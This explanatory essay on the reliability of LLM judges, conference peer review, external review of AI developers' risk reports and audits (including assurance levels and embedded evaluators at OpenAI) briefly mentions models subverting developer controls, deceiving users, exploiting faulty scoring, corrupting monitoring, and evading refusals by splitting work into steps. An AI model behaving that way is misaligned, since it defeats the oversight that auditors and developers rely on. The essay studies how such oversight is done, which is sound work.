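Norman and colleagues recommend, as a minimum, reporting a chance-corrected measure, swapping the positions of the answers, repeating each comparison at least three times, and using at least two benchmarks, one based on preferences and one on correctness. They would call a judge with an alpha above 0.95 across repeated runs reliable only if its position bias is also below 0.10. This limit on bias is rather generous, because a judge could still choose one position almost 60% of the time.

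These checks don't show whether the judge catches the errors that matter to the clinic. A doctor could test this by inserting a realistic error, such as a wrong dose or a missing warning, into each of 50 good answers and counting how many the judge rejects. The judge should also score the original answers, because a judge that rejects everything would catch every error. Even if it caught all 50 errors, its true miss rate for such errors could still be as high as about 6%.

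The result determines how much work the judge can take over. Suppose 800 of the clinic's 10,000 monthly answers are bad. If the judge had the same error rates as the MKA agent, it would fail about 193 good answers and pass about 57 bad ones, which would reach patients. Reviewers would have to read roughly 940 rejected answers instead of all 10,000.

Those error rates are probably too optimistic for medical advice, because the MKA agent was checking for features that experts had already specified. When Theimer-Lienhard and colleagues used LLM judges to check medical training data, the judges found only three of six factual errors and one of four hallucinations. These samples are too small for a precise estimate, but a judge that missed half of the clinic's bad answers would let 400 through every month. The clinic could still use such a judge to choose which answers a nurse reads first, but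 not to decide which answers can skip review.

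## How dependable is peer review?

Peer review is fairly good at rejecting weak papers, but whether a decent paper is accepted depends heavily on who reviews it. The best evidence comes from NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference that has twice assigned the same papers to two separate committees. The committees disagreed on about a quarter of them.

### What do reviewers do, and what do they leave out?

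*Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023) describes how NeurIPS reviewed the 9,122 papers submitted in 2021. Reviewers saw the papers without the authors' names. Area chairs, who each oversaw a group of papers, recommended reviewers, and almost every paper received at least three written reports with scores. Authors had a week to reply. The reviewers then discussed the paper, and the area chair summed up and recommended a decision. More senior chairs tried to keep standards even across the conference and helped settle borderline cases. All committee members were unpaid.

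Reviewers usually judge the manuscript without repeating the work behind it. In *An ICLR Acceptance Says Less Than It Used To*, Arbuzov, Bei and Mosbacker (2026) assume that a review takes three hours, which is enough time to read a paper closely but not to rerun experiments that took months. Even when a paper contains its whole argument, reviewers may not read all of it. STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, requires full proofs of the main claims but lets the committee decide whether to read most of the material after the first twelve pages.

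If the clinic submitted a paper reporting that 92% of its model's answers were good, reviewers could object that 200 answers were too few or that the rubric ignored missing warnings. They would be unlikely to discover that someone had deleted the 20 worst answers from the spreadsheet.

### What happened when two committees judged the same papers?

Corinna Cortes and Neil Lawrence ran the first NeurIPS experiment when they chaired the conference in 2014, sending 166 papers through two independent committees. *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (Cortes and Lawrence, 2021) reports that both committees accepted 22 papers and both rejected 101. They split on the other 43, or 25.9% (the article misprints this as 25.0%). In 2021, Beygelzimer and colleagues repeated the experiment with 882 papers, without telling the committees which papers had a duplicate. The committees split on 203, or 23.0%.

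These figures should be compared with the disagreement expected by chance. If each committee accepts a share p of the papers at random, the probability that the first accepts a paper and the second rejects it is p(1 − p). The reverse is equally likely, so chance disagreement is 2p(1 − p). At the 2021 acceptance rate of 22.7%, this is 2 × 0.227 × 0.773 = 35.1%. Kappa is 1 − (observed disagreement / chance disagreement).

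| | 2014 | 2021, all papers | 2021, without withdrawn papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Papers | 166 | 882 | 764 |
| Split decisions | 43 (25.9%) | 203 (23.0%) | 203 (26.6%) |
| Average acceptance rate | 26.2% | 22.7% | 26.2% |
| Chance disagreement, 2p(1 − p) | 38.7% | 35.1% | 38.7% |
| Kappa | 0.33 | 0.34 | 0.31 |

(Beygelzimer and colleagues round the 2014 acceptance rate to 25%, which gives a chance disagreement of 37.5%.)

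The last column matters because authors withdrew 118 of the 2021 papers after seeing the first reviews, and the 23.0% figure counts all of them as agreement. Both committees would probably have rejected most of these papers, so leaving them out may understate agreement, but the apparent improvement since 2014 depends on how one treats them. By any of these measures, the committees were only about a third of the way from chance to perfect agreement.

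The disagreement has a larger effect on the list of accepted papers. In 2021, when one committee accepted a paper, the other rejected it 50.6% of the time. When one committee rejected a paper, the other also rejected it 85.1% of the time. Rejections look much more dependable partly because committees reject most papers anyway. A second committee deciding at random would have confirmed about 77% of rejections.

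The two committees agreed least about which papers were outstanding. One chose 29 papers for talks or other special attention and the other chose 25, but only three papers were on both lists. About one would have been on both by chance.

Area chairs had marked which decisions could easily have gone the other way, and counting those as agreement lowers the disagreement rate from 23.0% to 16.0%. But for 24 papers, each committee was unanimous and the two reached opposite decisions, so an author whose reviewers all agree can't assume that other reviewers would reach the same decision.

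### Why do reviewers disagree?

Cortes and Lawrence divided the variation in the 2014 scores into three parts. Differences between papers that all reviewers recognised accounted for 1.28 units of variance, differences in reviewers' general strictness for 0.24, and each reviewer's particular opinion of a paper for 1.27. Once the conference had corrected for strictness, about half of the remaining variation was specific to the reviewer. Without that correction, the reliability of one reviewer's score would be 1.28 / 2.79 = 0.46, which is higher than the 0.27 for the psychiatrists who rated mental health replies.

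Even this may overstate the reviewers' reliability. If half of the variation in single scores reflects the paper, the Spearman-Brown formula predicts a correlation of 0.75 between the averages of two groups of three reviewers, but the two committees' average scores correlated at only 0.55. Cortes and Lawrence treat 0.55 as consistent with their model, but they compare it with 0.50, the model's figure for two single reviews. Their simulation with three reviewers also overestimated agreement, predicting that a second committee would keep about 63% of the accepted papers. The real one kept about half, although the sample is small enough that chance could explain the gap. One possible reason is that reviewers on the same committee influence each other, so some of their agreement comes from discussion.

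Two reviewers can agree that a proof is correct but split on whether to accept the paper because they disagree about whether anyone needs it. Conferences have limited space, and they ask whether a paper is new and interesting as well as sound. Neither experiment measured agreement about correctness separately, so the 23% and 26% figures could make reviewers look worse at checking facts than they are. The figures could also make them look better than they are, if both committees overlooked the same mistakes.

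Cortes and Lawrence checked review scores against later citations. Among 414 accepted papers, scores had almost no correlation with citations seven years later (0.05). They also traced 680 rejected papers to other outlets, and among these, papers with higher scores tended to receive more citations. They conclude that reviewers in 2014 were good at identifying poor papers and bad at identifying good ones. That seems broadly right, though citations also depend on fashion and publicity, and a correlation is harder to detect among accepted papers because their scores are all fairly high.

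### Is peer review becoming less consistent?

ICLR, another large machine learning conference, publishes its reviews, so researchers can estimate without running an experiment what a second committee would have decided. Huang (2026), in *The Review Lottery*, applied a statistical model to 134,912 reviews from 2017 to 2025 to separate the quality of each paper from disagreement among its reviewers. Huang then used the model to simulate two committees for every paper. The simulated committees disagreed on 20–25% of the papers.

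The real figure is probably somewhat higher. Huang's simulated committees of four reviewers disagreed on 21.9% of papers, while NeurIPS 2021 observed 26.6% disagreement among papers that reached a decision. One likely cause is that the public scores were recorded after the reviewers had discussed the paper. If discussion brought their scores closer together, the model counts that agreement as evidence of the paper's quality. Huang also wrote the analysis plan after fitting the model and describes the main results as exploratory.

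Arbuzov and colleagues used first-round ratings, most of which were given before reviewers had influenced each other. They estimate that two independent opinions of the same paper correlated at 0.27 in 2023 and 0.19 in 2027. In their simulation, a second committee would have accepted 56% of the papers the first committee accepted in 2023, and 47% in 2027. Since both simulated committees accept 32% of papers, these figures correspond to kappas of about 0.36 and 0.22.

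At least up to 2025, reviewers disagreed about any one paper roughly as much as before, but fewer papers stood out. The share of ratings that were a clear accept fell from 12.0% to 7.8%, and by 2025 six ratings in ten were just above or just below the acceptance threshold, so ordinary differences of opinion decided more cases.

Most of the drop in 2027 came from fewer reviews per paper and a coarser rating scale. Papers had received an average of 3.1 reviews by early November, compared with about 3.9 the year before, and the scale had four levels instead of six. In the simulation, 21% of papers had an average rating exactly at the cutoff, so the program had to choose among them at random. Arbuzov and colleagues define a good paper as one that would rank in the top 32% if very many people reviewed it. By that definition, the share of good papers on the accepted list fell by 5.4 percentage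 points between 2026 and 2027, and the two changes account for 4.7 of those points.

These are estimates of what would happen if first-round ratings alone decided the outcome. They leave out the authors' replies and the area chairs' judgement, and the 2027 ratings come from early in the discussion period. Huang found no clear trend in the consistency of final decisions up to 2025, and Arbuzov and colleagues found none in final ratings over a similar period. The evidence for a decline is therefore limited to first-round ratings.

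Discussion makes reviewers' scores more alike. Among papers not withdrawn from ICLR 2025, the correlation between two reviews of the same paper rose from 0.15 to 0.33. Arbuzov and colleagues simulated similar changes, in which low scores mostly moved up towards the others, without adding any new information about the papers. The correlation still rose, to 0.26, but the share of good papers among those accepted fell from 61.3% to 57.7%.

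Real discussions can correct mistakes, but this simulation couldn't measure how often they do. NeurIPS 2021 is a better check because two committees reviewed the same papers separately, and corrections based on the papers themselves should bring the committees' scores closer together. The correlation between their average scores was 0.575 before discussion and 0.586 afterwards, so discussion seems to have done little to reduce the role of luck.

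### Can language models review papers?

*Can AI Be a Good Peer Reviewer?* (Wu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes automated reviewers that range from single models trained on past reviews to teams in which each agent examines one aspect of a paper, such as its experiments or clarity.

In *How Closely Do LLM Reviews Align with Human Peer Review?*, Camelo-Guerrero and Diaz-Rodriguez (2026) asked GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 to review 300 papers submitted to ICLR 2026. ICLR had rejected 100 of them, accepted 100 as posters and chosen 100 for talks, its highest category. Each model reviewed every paper once, with the same instructions and no internet access. The researchers removed the conference's decision from the files.

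Gemini, GPT-5.4 and Claude all gave higher ratings to accepted papers than to rejected ones, but none distinguished talks from posters. Human reviewers did, with a median rating of 6.5 for talks and 5.33 for posters. Gemini gave the highest ratings. Its median for rejected papers was 6, the same as GPT-5.4's and Claude's for accepted ones, so a conference couldn't use one cutoff for all three. The models' reviews more often included complaints about missing comparisons with earlier methods, while human reviews more often included concerns about the amount of computation required.

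The comparison favours the human reviewers. ICLR used their ratings when making its decisions, so the ratings and decisions were bound to match to some extent. The human figure is also an average of several reviews, which can show finer differences than a single rating from a model. The results support using a model for a first opinion on whether a paper is weak, but they don't show whether the models or the people were better at finding real faults.

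*APRES* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) imitated the NeurIPS experiments to test how consistently models select papers. A model compared papers in pairs to rank them all, and the top quarter counted as accepted. The team then compared the accepted lists from different models, or from two runs of the same model. Many pairs of lists differed on a smaller share of papers than the 23% on which the human committees disagreed in 2021.

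The lists were most alike when the models came from the same family, such as OpenAI's o1 and o3 or two versions of Gemini 2.5. Some pairs from different families disagreed more often than they would by chance. The developer shouldn't matter so much if all the models were picking out the same good papers, so some of the agreement probably comes from preferences that related models share. The rankings weren't arbitrary, though, because papers the conferences had accepted tended to rank higher.

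Peer review of papers can also be consistent without being accurate. Cortes and Lawrence point out that two committees would always agree if they simply accepted the papers with the most references. They add that some inconsistency can protect authors. If one human committee undervalues an unusual kind of paper, another may accept it, but if every conference used the same model, the paper might be rejected everywhere for the same reason.

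Automated reviews can also look more careful than they are. In *Articulate Intuition or Genuine Analysis?* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026), an LLM judge scored the reasoning in peer reviews from 1 to 5. Reviews by an AI agent averaged 3.50 and human reviews 2.86, but differences in length and venue explained 74% of the gap. The judge did not have access to the papers, so it could give a high score to a precise criticism that was false.

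### How are conferences responding to AI-written papers?

ICLR 2027 had 40,458 papers under review in early November 2026, more than twice as many as the year before. AI writing tools are an obvious possible cause of the increase, but Arbuzov and colleagues note that they did not test this.

STOC's organisers are more direct about the cause. In STOC's *Explaining the New Policies* (2026), they write that AI has made it much easier to produce papers on important problems without understanding the problem or the field. They worry about having too many papers to discuss properly, a larger share of mediocre ones, and speakers who can't answer basic questions about their own results. They present the new rules for 2027 as experiments:

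| Rule | The organisers' reason |
|---|---|
| At most five submissions per author | Keeps the number of papers low enough for real discussion |
| Authors' names are visible to reviewers | Authors should stand behind their work, and conflicts of interest are easier to avoid |
| All submissions are public | Discourages unfinished drafts, and lets reviewers use LLMs without breaching confidentiality |
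| A video of 20–30 minutes in which an author explains the paper | Shows whether the authors understand the result and can present it |
| Authors and reviewers may use LLMs, with disclosure | The tools can help to check proofs and earlier work, but people remain responsible |

STOC's cap of five papers per author hasn't kept the conference small. It had about 800 submissions in each of the two previous years, and the organisers expected between 1,200 and 1,600 for 2027, or perhaps many more without new rules. STOC's public list has 1,665. Few people write more than five theory papers for one conference, so the cap mainly stops extreme cases. CVPR, a computer vision conference, allows 25 papers per author, but it has added a rule that may do more to limit newcomers who submit in bulk. An author may submit only one paper whose authors all lack the publication record to serve as reviewers.

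The video is the most interesting of STOC's rules because it tests whether authors can explain their proof, which a manuscript no longer shows. STOC's *Author Video Instructions* don't require reviewers to watch the video, but allow them to reject a paper solely because the talk is poor. This could stop people from submitting proofs they can't explain. The video doesn't test whether the proof is correct, since an author can clearly and confidently explain an argument with a gap in it. The rule could also exclude a correct and important result because the person who obtained it with AI doesn't understand it well. That makes sense for a conference whose purpose includes talks and conversation, but it would be a poor way to decide which results are true.

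Showing authors' names has a drawback too, because reviewers may trust a famous author's long proof and examine a stranger's more suspiciously. Anonymous review was supposed to prevent this.

Feige (2026) observes in *A track system for handling submissions to competitive TCS conferences* that work done almost entirely by AI increasingly matches the quality of papers at major theory conferences. Reviewers therefore can't reject such papers on sight and have to work out which ones are correct.

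### Do reviewers catch errors in AI-written work?

Good evidence on this question is lacking. The studies of NeurIPS and ICLR measured whether reviewers agreed with each other, and none of them planted errors in AI-written papers to see how many of the errors reviewers would catch.

The 2021 NeurIPS experiment includes a few relevant cases from before AI-written papers were common. The conference planned to accept any paper that either committee recommended, unless it had a fatal flaw. It rejected four recommended papers because of such flaws, including one that the recommending committee had singled out for special attention. In two other cases, the committees disagreed about whether a flaw was fatal, and the conference accepted both papers on conditions. A full set of reviewers can therefore miss a serious flaw or see it and not be concerned. Six cases are too few to show how often this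 happens, and the experiment couldn't detect flaws that both committees missed.

AI could make peer review harder. A reviewer with three hours may look more closely when the writing is clumsy or the choice of method is odd, but a model can produce a faulty argument with neither warning sign. The author may also be less able to help, because someone who got a proof from a model last week may not know where it is weakest, as someone who spent a year on it often does.

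AI can also help to find mistakes. Before its 2026 deadline, STOC offered authors feedback from a version of Gemini adapted for mathematical rigour, as described in its *Experimental Program*. Authors could go further and supply a computer-checked proof. Most experimental research has no equivalent, so to check the clinic's paper, somebody would still have to open the files.

A conference could fairly easily measure how well its reviewers detect errors. With the authors' permission, it could insert a known mistake into some papers, half of them written mainly by AI, and count how often reviewers noticed. Until someone does this, it would be unwise to treat a paper's acceptance as proof that anyone has checked its results.

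### What happens when experts review a developer's own report?

AI developers also publish reports on the risks of their models, and some ask outside experts to review those reports. In March 2026, for example, METR published a review of Anthropic's report on sabotage. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, published in May 2026, shows more clearly what such a review can achieve, because METR accepted Anthropic's conclusion but not its argument.

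Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research and development. It reasoned that the model couldn't easily replace an entry-level researcher at the company, so the model was not close to automating AI research. Anthropic treated AI research as an early warning for other fields, such as biology. The model had already reached the top scores on most of the company's autonomy tests, so the argument relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees.

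Anthropic gave METR its internal review of the report, the survey questions, details of its follow-up with participants, and some results from its monitoring for faster AI progress. The two organisations also discussed the report in a shared online channel. But METR received only summaries of the follow-up conversations, so it had to rely on Anthropic's account of them.

Seeing the survey questions made a large difference. The key question asked whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the tools around it. The lowest answer was "Unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%. If all 16 employees had put the chance at 40%, they would all have chosen "Unlikely", and the survey would have looked unanimous. A 40% chance is far too high to support the claim that the risk is very low.

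Five employees had initially given a higher answer. Anthropic contacted them and reported that they had either been thinking of a different threshold or become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. It then stated that no participant believed the model met the threshold. METR objected that people may feel pressure to give a reassuring answer when talking to colleagues, although it saw no sign of strong pressure in this case. Anthropic also followed up only on the worrying answers, so nobody checked whether any of the other 11 participants had misunderstood the question in the opposite direction.

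METR also objected that the survey's wording could have nudged employees towards low estimates, since one heading referred to capabilities "that we don't expect to see". METR's own experiments had shown that people are poor at judging how AI affects their work. It would have had doubts even about a perfect survey, because AI could greatly speed up research without fully automating it. If models did all the engineering and experiments while people only chose the direction, progress could still become dangerously fast. METR also wanted evidence for the assumption that AI research would be automated before other dangerous fields.

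METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low. It relied on its own tests of the model and the fact that people had used Opus 4.6 for months without any credible report of it automating a field of research. METR writes that without this evidence it would probably have disagreed. The evidence is reasonable support for the conclusion in May, but much of it didn't exist when Anthropic released the model and so couldn't have justified the release.

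The process resembled an exchange between authors and referees. METR sent Anthropic a list of disagreements on 25 March and a draft review on 14 April. On 27 April, METR delivered two reviews, one of the report as it stood and one that accounted for corrections it expected Anthropic to make.

The corrections METR expected were small. One of the five employees had never directly answered the key question, even after the follow-up, so Anthropic's statement about "none of the participants" was wrong. METR's original review listed this as a significant problem, but the updated review dropped it because METR expected Anthropic to make clear that the answer was missing. METR also expected Anthropic to add the word "modest" to its description of the improved tools. The survey's lowest answer was still "below 50%", and METR's objections to the reasoning remained. The review therefore made the description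 of the evidence more accurate without strengthening the evidence.

Anthropic could also have vetoed publication of the review. To its credit, it let the critical review be published without removing any passages. But readers can't tell how many unfavourable reviews, if any, developers have vetoed. METR wants future agreements to let developers remove sensitive information but not block a review.

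A developer can also choose not to have a review. The blogger thezvi writes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the trust that can request an outside review of Anthropic's risk reports did not request one for the August 2026 edition. That edition included a review by Claude, which raised at least one substantial concern. Such a review may help Anthropic improve a draft, but it is a poor substitute for one by an outside expert, because Claude is reviewing its own developer's case for the safety of Claude models.

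Reviewing a developer's argument differs from building an independent case. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, METR made its own assessment of the risks from AI agents working inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, with the companies' participation. An assessor doing this can decide which dangers to consider and what evidence to seek, as far as the companies allow. When METR reviewed Anthropic's chapter, it started from the danger Anthropic had chosen and Anthropic's survey. METR could show that the survey didn't support the conclusion, but needed other evidence to judge whether the conclusion was true.

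## What can an audit establish?

An audit can establish whether a specific claim was true of the systems and period the auditor examined. Unlike a peer reviewer, an auditor collects evidence, but the conclusion is only as reliable as the access and sample behind it. AI developers still largely decide what auditors may see and publish.

### How does an audit work?

Suppose an insurer asks for an audit of the clinic's claim that a nurse sees every message about chest pain within the hour. The auditor first turns the claim into criteria that a message can pass or fail. The hour could start when the patient presses "send" or when the software forwards the message to a nurse. The clinic might prefer the later start, because it leaves out any delay in the software. The auditor also has to decide whether opening a message counts as seeing it or whether the nurse must reply.

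The scope sets which months and branches the audit covers, and whether nights and weekends count. An audit of weekday messages could be accurate and still mislead a patient who writes on a Sunday. The auditor also needs access to the server logs themselves, because if the clinic copied the messages into a spreadsheet first, someone could leave out the late ones.

Suppose the software tagged 400 messages as chest pain last month, and the auditor checks 60 of them at random. A single late message disproves the claim, because the clinic said "every", but finding none doesn't prove it. If 18 of the 400 were late, a sample of 60 would still miss all of them about one time in 20. Here a program could check all 400 time stamps, but that isn't possible when each check takes an hour of a doctor's time.

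Even a complete check would cover only the messages the software tagged. A patient who wrote "there's an elephant sitting on me" may have gone into the ordinary queue. So the auditor also reads 300 of the other 9,600 messages and finds two about chest pain. That suggests about 64 missed messages a month, but because the sample is so small, the true number could be from about 8 to 230. The auditor can also send test messages in different wordings to see which ones the software tags.

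Interviews can reveal what doesn't appear in the logs. If the nurses open all the waiting messages at once to stop the clock and read them later, the claim is false even though every time stamp is accurate.

The auditor then gives an opinion, and the standard forms from financial auditing would work here. A clean opinion means that the claim holds in all important respects, and a qualified opinion means that it holds apart from a stated problem. An adverse opinion means that the claim is wrong. If the auditor couldn't get enough evidence to judge, they should issue a disclaimer, which gives no opinion. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to hold it against a company if it refuses access without a good reason. Otherwise, a company with something to hide would be better off refusing.

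The clinic might then retrain the software on the messages it missed, possibly before the auditor publishes anything. Early repairs protect patients, but if the published report describes only the repaired system, outsiders won't learn how long the fault lasted. The report should therefore describe the system before and after the repair. The auditor should follow up a few months later with new messages, because the clinic could have fixed the software only for the old ones.

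The opinion also goes out of date. If the clinic changes its model in May, an audit from April may describe a system that no longer exists. Brundage and colleagues propose that every finding list the assumptions it depends on and lapse when one of them stops being true. They would examine slow-changing things, such as management and safety culture, once or twice a year, and add reviews after a new release or a serious incident. Automated monitoring would cover settings that can change daily.

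### Auditing outputs: New York City's hiring law

New York City's Local Law 144 requires a narrow kind of audit. Employers who use certain automated tools to choose among candidates for jobs or promotions must have an independent auditor test the tools for bias. The employers must also publish a summary of the audit and notify candidates. The city began enforcing the law on 5 July 2023, the date CIO Dive had reported when the final rule came out.

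The main calculation is an impact ratio, which compares how often the tool selects people from different groups. Suppose a tool screens 600 men and 400 women, and selects 180 of the men (30%) and 96 of the women (24%). The impact ratio for women is 24 / 30 = 0.80. US agencies have long treated a ratio below 0.80 as a rough warning sign of discrimination, but Local Law 144 sets no minimum. An employer could publish a ratio of 0.50 and still meet the audit requirement, although other discrimination laws would apply.

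The auditor can establish that the ratio is correct for the data supplied. The calculation doesn't show whether the tool picks good workers or whether recruiters follow its scores. It also doesn't show whether the tool disadvantages older or disabled applicants, because the law requires ratios only for sex, race and ethnicity. In some circumstances an employer may rely on data from other employers, so the published ratio might not reflect its own applicants.

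An audit requirement also depends on someone checking that employers comply. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection is responsible for this, and in December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published an audit of its enforcement. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the Comptroller called enforcement "ineffective" and criticised the department's complaint handling and the accuracy of its compliance reviews. Timko and Schmidt, in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, add incomplete documentation, inadequate reviews of the bias audits themselves and little enforcement beyond responding to complaints. Waiting for complaints is a particular weakness here because rejected applicants may never learn that a program made the choice.

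The Comptroller's staff also looked at 32 companies that the department had reviewed. *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026) reports that the department had found one case of non-compliance, while the state auditors found 17 potential cases. These figures don't give a rate of law-breaking, because they count instances rather than companies and nobody had yet established that the 17 were violations. But they suggest the department's reviews missed a lot. The Comptroller made 13 recommendations, and Timko and Schmidt write that the department has promised to adopt most of them.

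### Auditing a whole company

A bias audit asks about one tool's results. Brundage and colleagues argue that an audit of a leading AI developer should cover the whole company, because an auditor can be right about one system and wrong about the danger. They describe four ways this can happen, each of which could also happen at the clinic:

| Mistake | At an AI developer | At the clinic |
|---|---|---|
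| Examining the best-behaved system | The public chatbot is well controlled, but an internal research model has wider permissions and fewer safeguards | The auditor tests the patient service and never hears of a second model that drafts referral letters |
| Relying on an old configuration | The company enables a new tool or relaxes a filter after the audit | Staff change the model's instructions a week later |
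| Assuming that safe parts make a safe whole | A model refuses harmful requests in a chat but helps with them when software splits the work into steps | The model and the booking system each work, but together they give an urgent case an appointment in three weeks |
| Checking the wrong boundary | The public service is secure, but thieves can copy the model from a training server | Patients need a password, but the message archive doesn't |

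To avoid these mistakes, the auditor has to look at the company's models, software and computing hardware, and at how it makes decisions. Training a large model takes a great deal of computing power, so if a company can't account for how it used its chips, it may have trained a model that the auditor doesn't know about.

How confident the auditor can be depends on time and access. Brundage and colleagues divide audits into four AI Assurance Levels (AALs):

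| Level | Length and access | What an auditor could conclude | What the auditor could miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months; queries to several versions of a model and some internal information about it | Standard tests found no sign of a particular dangerous ability | Abilities that take expert prompting to bring out; practice that departs from written policy; any deliberate concealment |
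| AAL-2, moderate | At least several months; internal records, samples of training logs and interviews across departments | The company's own test results are reproducible, and it followed its release rules in this case | Problems outside the sample; secret training runs; sophisticated fraud |
| AAL-3, high | Several years; full access to models, continuous monitoring and authority to examine anything | The company has carried out no large training run that it didn't disclose | Deception that corrupts the monitoring itself; tampered hardware |
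| AAL-4, very high | Permanent; several separate teams, tamper-evident records and unannounced inspections | The company kept to agreed limits, even if it was trying to cheat | Methods of evasion that nobody has thought of |

The first two levels differ most in how much the auditor relies on what the company says. At AAL-1, an auditor of the clinic would send the model test questions, read the policy on chest pain and mostly believe what the managers said about following it. At AAL-2, the auditor would check those claims against the server logs. Both levels can expose carelessness, but neither is designed to catch a company that is determined to deceive. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that an AAL-1 assessment wouldn't count as an audit by the standards of some other fields.

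When the paper appeared in January 2026, only AAL-1 was achievable. The paper expected AAL-2 to become feasible by mid-2026 if companies and auditors invested in standard methods and in ways to protect trade secrets. Its most optimistic dates for AAL-3 and AAL-4 were early and late 2027, respectively. AAL-4, which is meant for purposes such as verifying an agreement between the United States and China, would need hardware that can prove what it has computed. For now, the paper recommends AAL-1 as the minimum for all frontier developers and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced.

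The levels are a proposal, and nobody seems to have tested whether an AAL-2 audit catches more faults than an AAL-1 audit of the same company. It seems very likely, since the auditor sees more. But more access can also leave a small team with more documents than it can review, and Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) makes a related point in its title. Permission to read everything establishes nothing until someone reads the relevant file and tests its contents.

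### What happens when a company chooses and pays its auditor?

An auditor who depends on a company for future work has a reason to please it. The best evidence on how much this matters comes from a randomised experiment that Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues ran with the pollution regulator in the Indian state of Gujarat. *Truth-telling by third-party audits and the response of polluting firms* (2013) reports the experiment.

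From 1996, Gujarat required plants that could pollute heavily to hire a private auditor every year. The auditor visited three times, measured the plant's air and water pollution, and reported to the plant and the regulator. Auditors worked in teams of four with degrees in relevant subjects, and had to renew their certification every two years. A firm couldn't audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and it could lose its certification for false reports.

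The regulator, the plants and the auditors all agreed that the reports were unreliable. Most were textile plants, and a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost around 40,000 rupees, but plants paid an average of about 24,000. At that price, some auditors probably never took the measurements. Several of the most reputable auditors had cut back or closed their auditing business because they couldn't produce accurate reports at a profit.

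The experiment covered 473 plants in 2009 and 2010. The researchers left 240 in the usual system and moved 233 to a reformed one with three changes:

- The researchers assigned auditors to plants at random.
- A central fund paid the auditors. In the first year everyone received 45,000 rupees per audit. In the second, the most accurate third received 52,500, the middle third 40,000 and the least accurate 35,000.
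- Independent technical staff repeated the measurements after 20% of the visits, usually within days. Auditors knew that this could happen.

The results are clearest for airborne particles, such as dust and soot. The table shows the share of readings just below the legal limit, between 75% and 100% of it.

| | Auditors' readings | Independent readings | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual system | 73% | 19% | 54 points |
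| Reformed system | 39% | 14% | 25 points |

In the usual system, auditors put nearly three-quarters of their readings in this narrow band, and the independent readings were generally much higher. The reform cut the excess by more than half. (The excess in the usual system is 60 points in the study's text, but 54 when calculated from its own numbers.) Auditors' accuracy improved for every pollutant the researchers examined.

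About six months after the last audits, plants in the reformed system also had lower emissions than those in the usual one. In another part of the experiment, the researchers increased official inspections from about two a year to about four. A preliminary analysis found no significant fall in pollution from this, so better incentives for auditors seem to have reduced pollution more than extra inspections did.

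Gujarat already had qualification requirements, rotation and penalties for auditors, which people often propose as safeguards for AI auditing, but these weren't enough while plants chose and paid their own auditors. The experiment made all its changes together, so it can't show whether the random assignment, the change in payment or the repeat measurements mattered most. A reform that copied only one of these changes might achieve much less.

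The reform worked partly because a second team could put a probe in the same chimney and compare its reading with the first team's. AI auditors have no such instrument for measuring whether a company's training encourages its models to deceive people. Repeat checks would be easiest for the factual parts of an AI audit, such as whether the company ran a test before release or whether a nurse opened a message by 3 p.m.

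Brundage and colleagues would let a company pay its own auditors up to AAL-2 and require someone else to pay from AAL-3. At AAL-2, they ask auditors to have other sources of income, disclose their terms and wait before moving between auditing and industry. Given what happened in Gujarat, those safeguards look too weak for an audit on which the public relies. An insurer or a regulator could collect a fee from every clinic in a region and assign the auditors. Clinics would still pay for the audits but would have no influence over the auditors.

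Refusing payment solves only part of the problem, because the auditor still needs the company's cooperation. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists its evaluations of recent Anthropic and OpenAI models as partnerships, and its evaluation of the Chinese models DeepSeek and Qwen as having no company involvement. Anyone can download the Chinese models and test them without permission, but they learn nothing about what happens inside the companies that way.

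An evaluator's affiliations, like money from the developer, can be a source of bias. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that critics have attacked some evaluators for close ties to effective altruism, a movement that has made AI risk one of its main causes. Such ties don't make a finding wrong, but they are a good reason to disclose funding and to use evaluators with different outlooks.

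### The agreements and promises of late 2026

In September 2026, the leaders of several AI companies called for outside evaluators to work inside their offices. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised them "employee-like access". Days later, more than 100 researchers and heads of organisations signed AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter on what it would take to make such evaluations credible. It sets five conditions:

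- Evaluators must be independent and keep editorial control, and no payment may depend on what they find.
- Each company should host several evaluation organisations, and let them say where their conclusions differ from one another's and from those of its staff.
- Evaluators should be able to publish their methods, findings and terms of access. A company may remove sensitive information only within a fixed time and for specified reasons.
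- Companies must not retaliate against evaluators for unflattering conclusions, and funding should continue when they reach them.
- Access should match that of senior employees who do similar work, including private conversations with staff.

Two months later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four organisations that would start work at the company.

| Organisation | What it will examine | Some of the terms |
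|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models try to subvert their developers' controls, and whether anyone would notice | Six people for four months; two public reports |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from scores on its attempts | Sets its own priorities within the agreed access |
| Transluce | Whether OpenAI's own tests detect deception, manipulation and the exploiting of faulty scoring | Six weeks from early December; no fee |
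| Goodfire | The internal workings of models during training | Reports mainly to OpenAI's researchers, but will also publish findings |

The terms of an embedded audit matter more than the label. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* is unusually open about them. Transluce will see the models' unedited reasoning, selected internal tests, many records of past test runs and written arguments that the models are safe. It has editorial control of its report, but OpenAI approves the people Transluce sends, decides on any request for more access and can ask Transluce to remove non-public information. Transluce will also examine at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but it can't publish results about such models, so the public report couldn't mention it if that model turned out to deceive its users.

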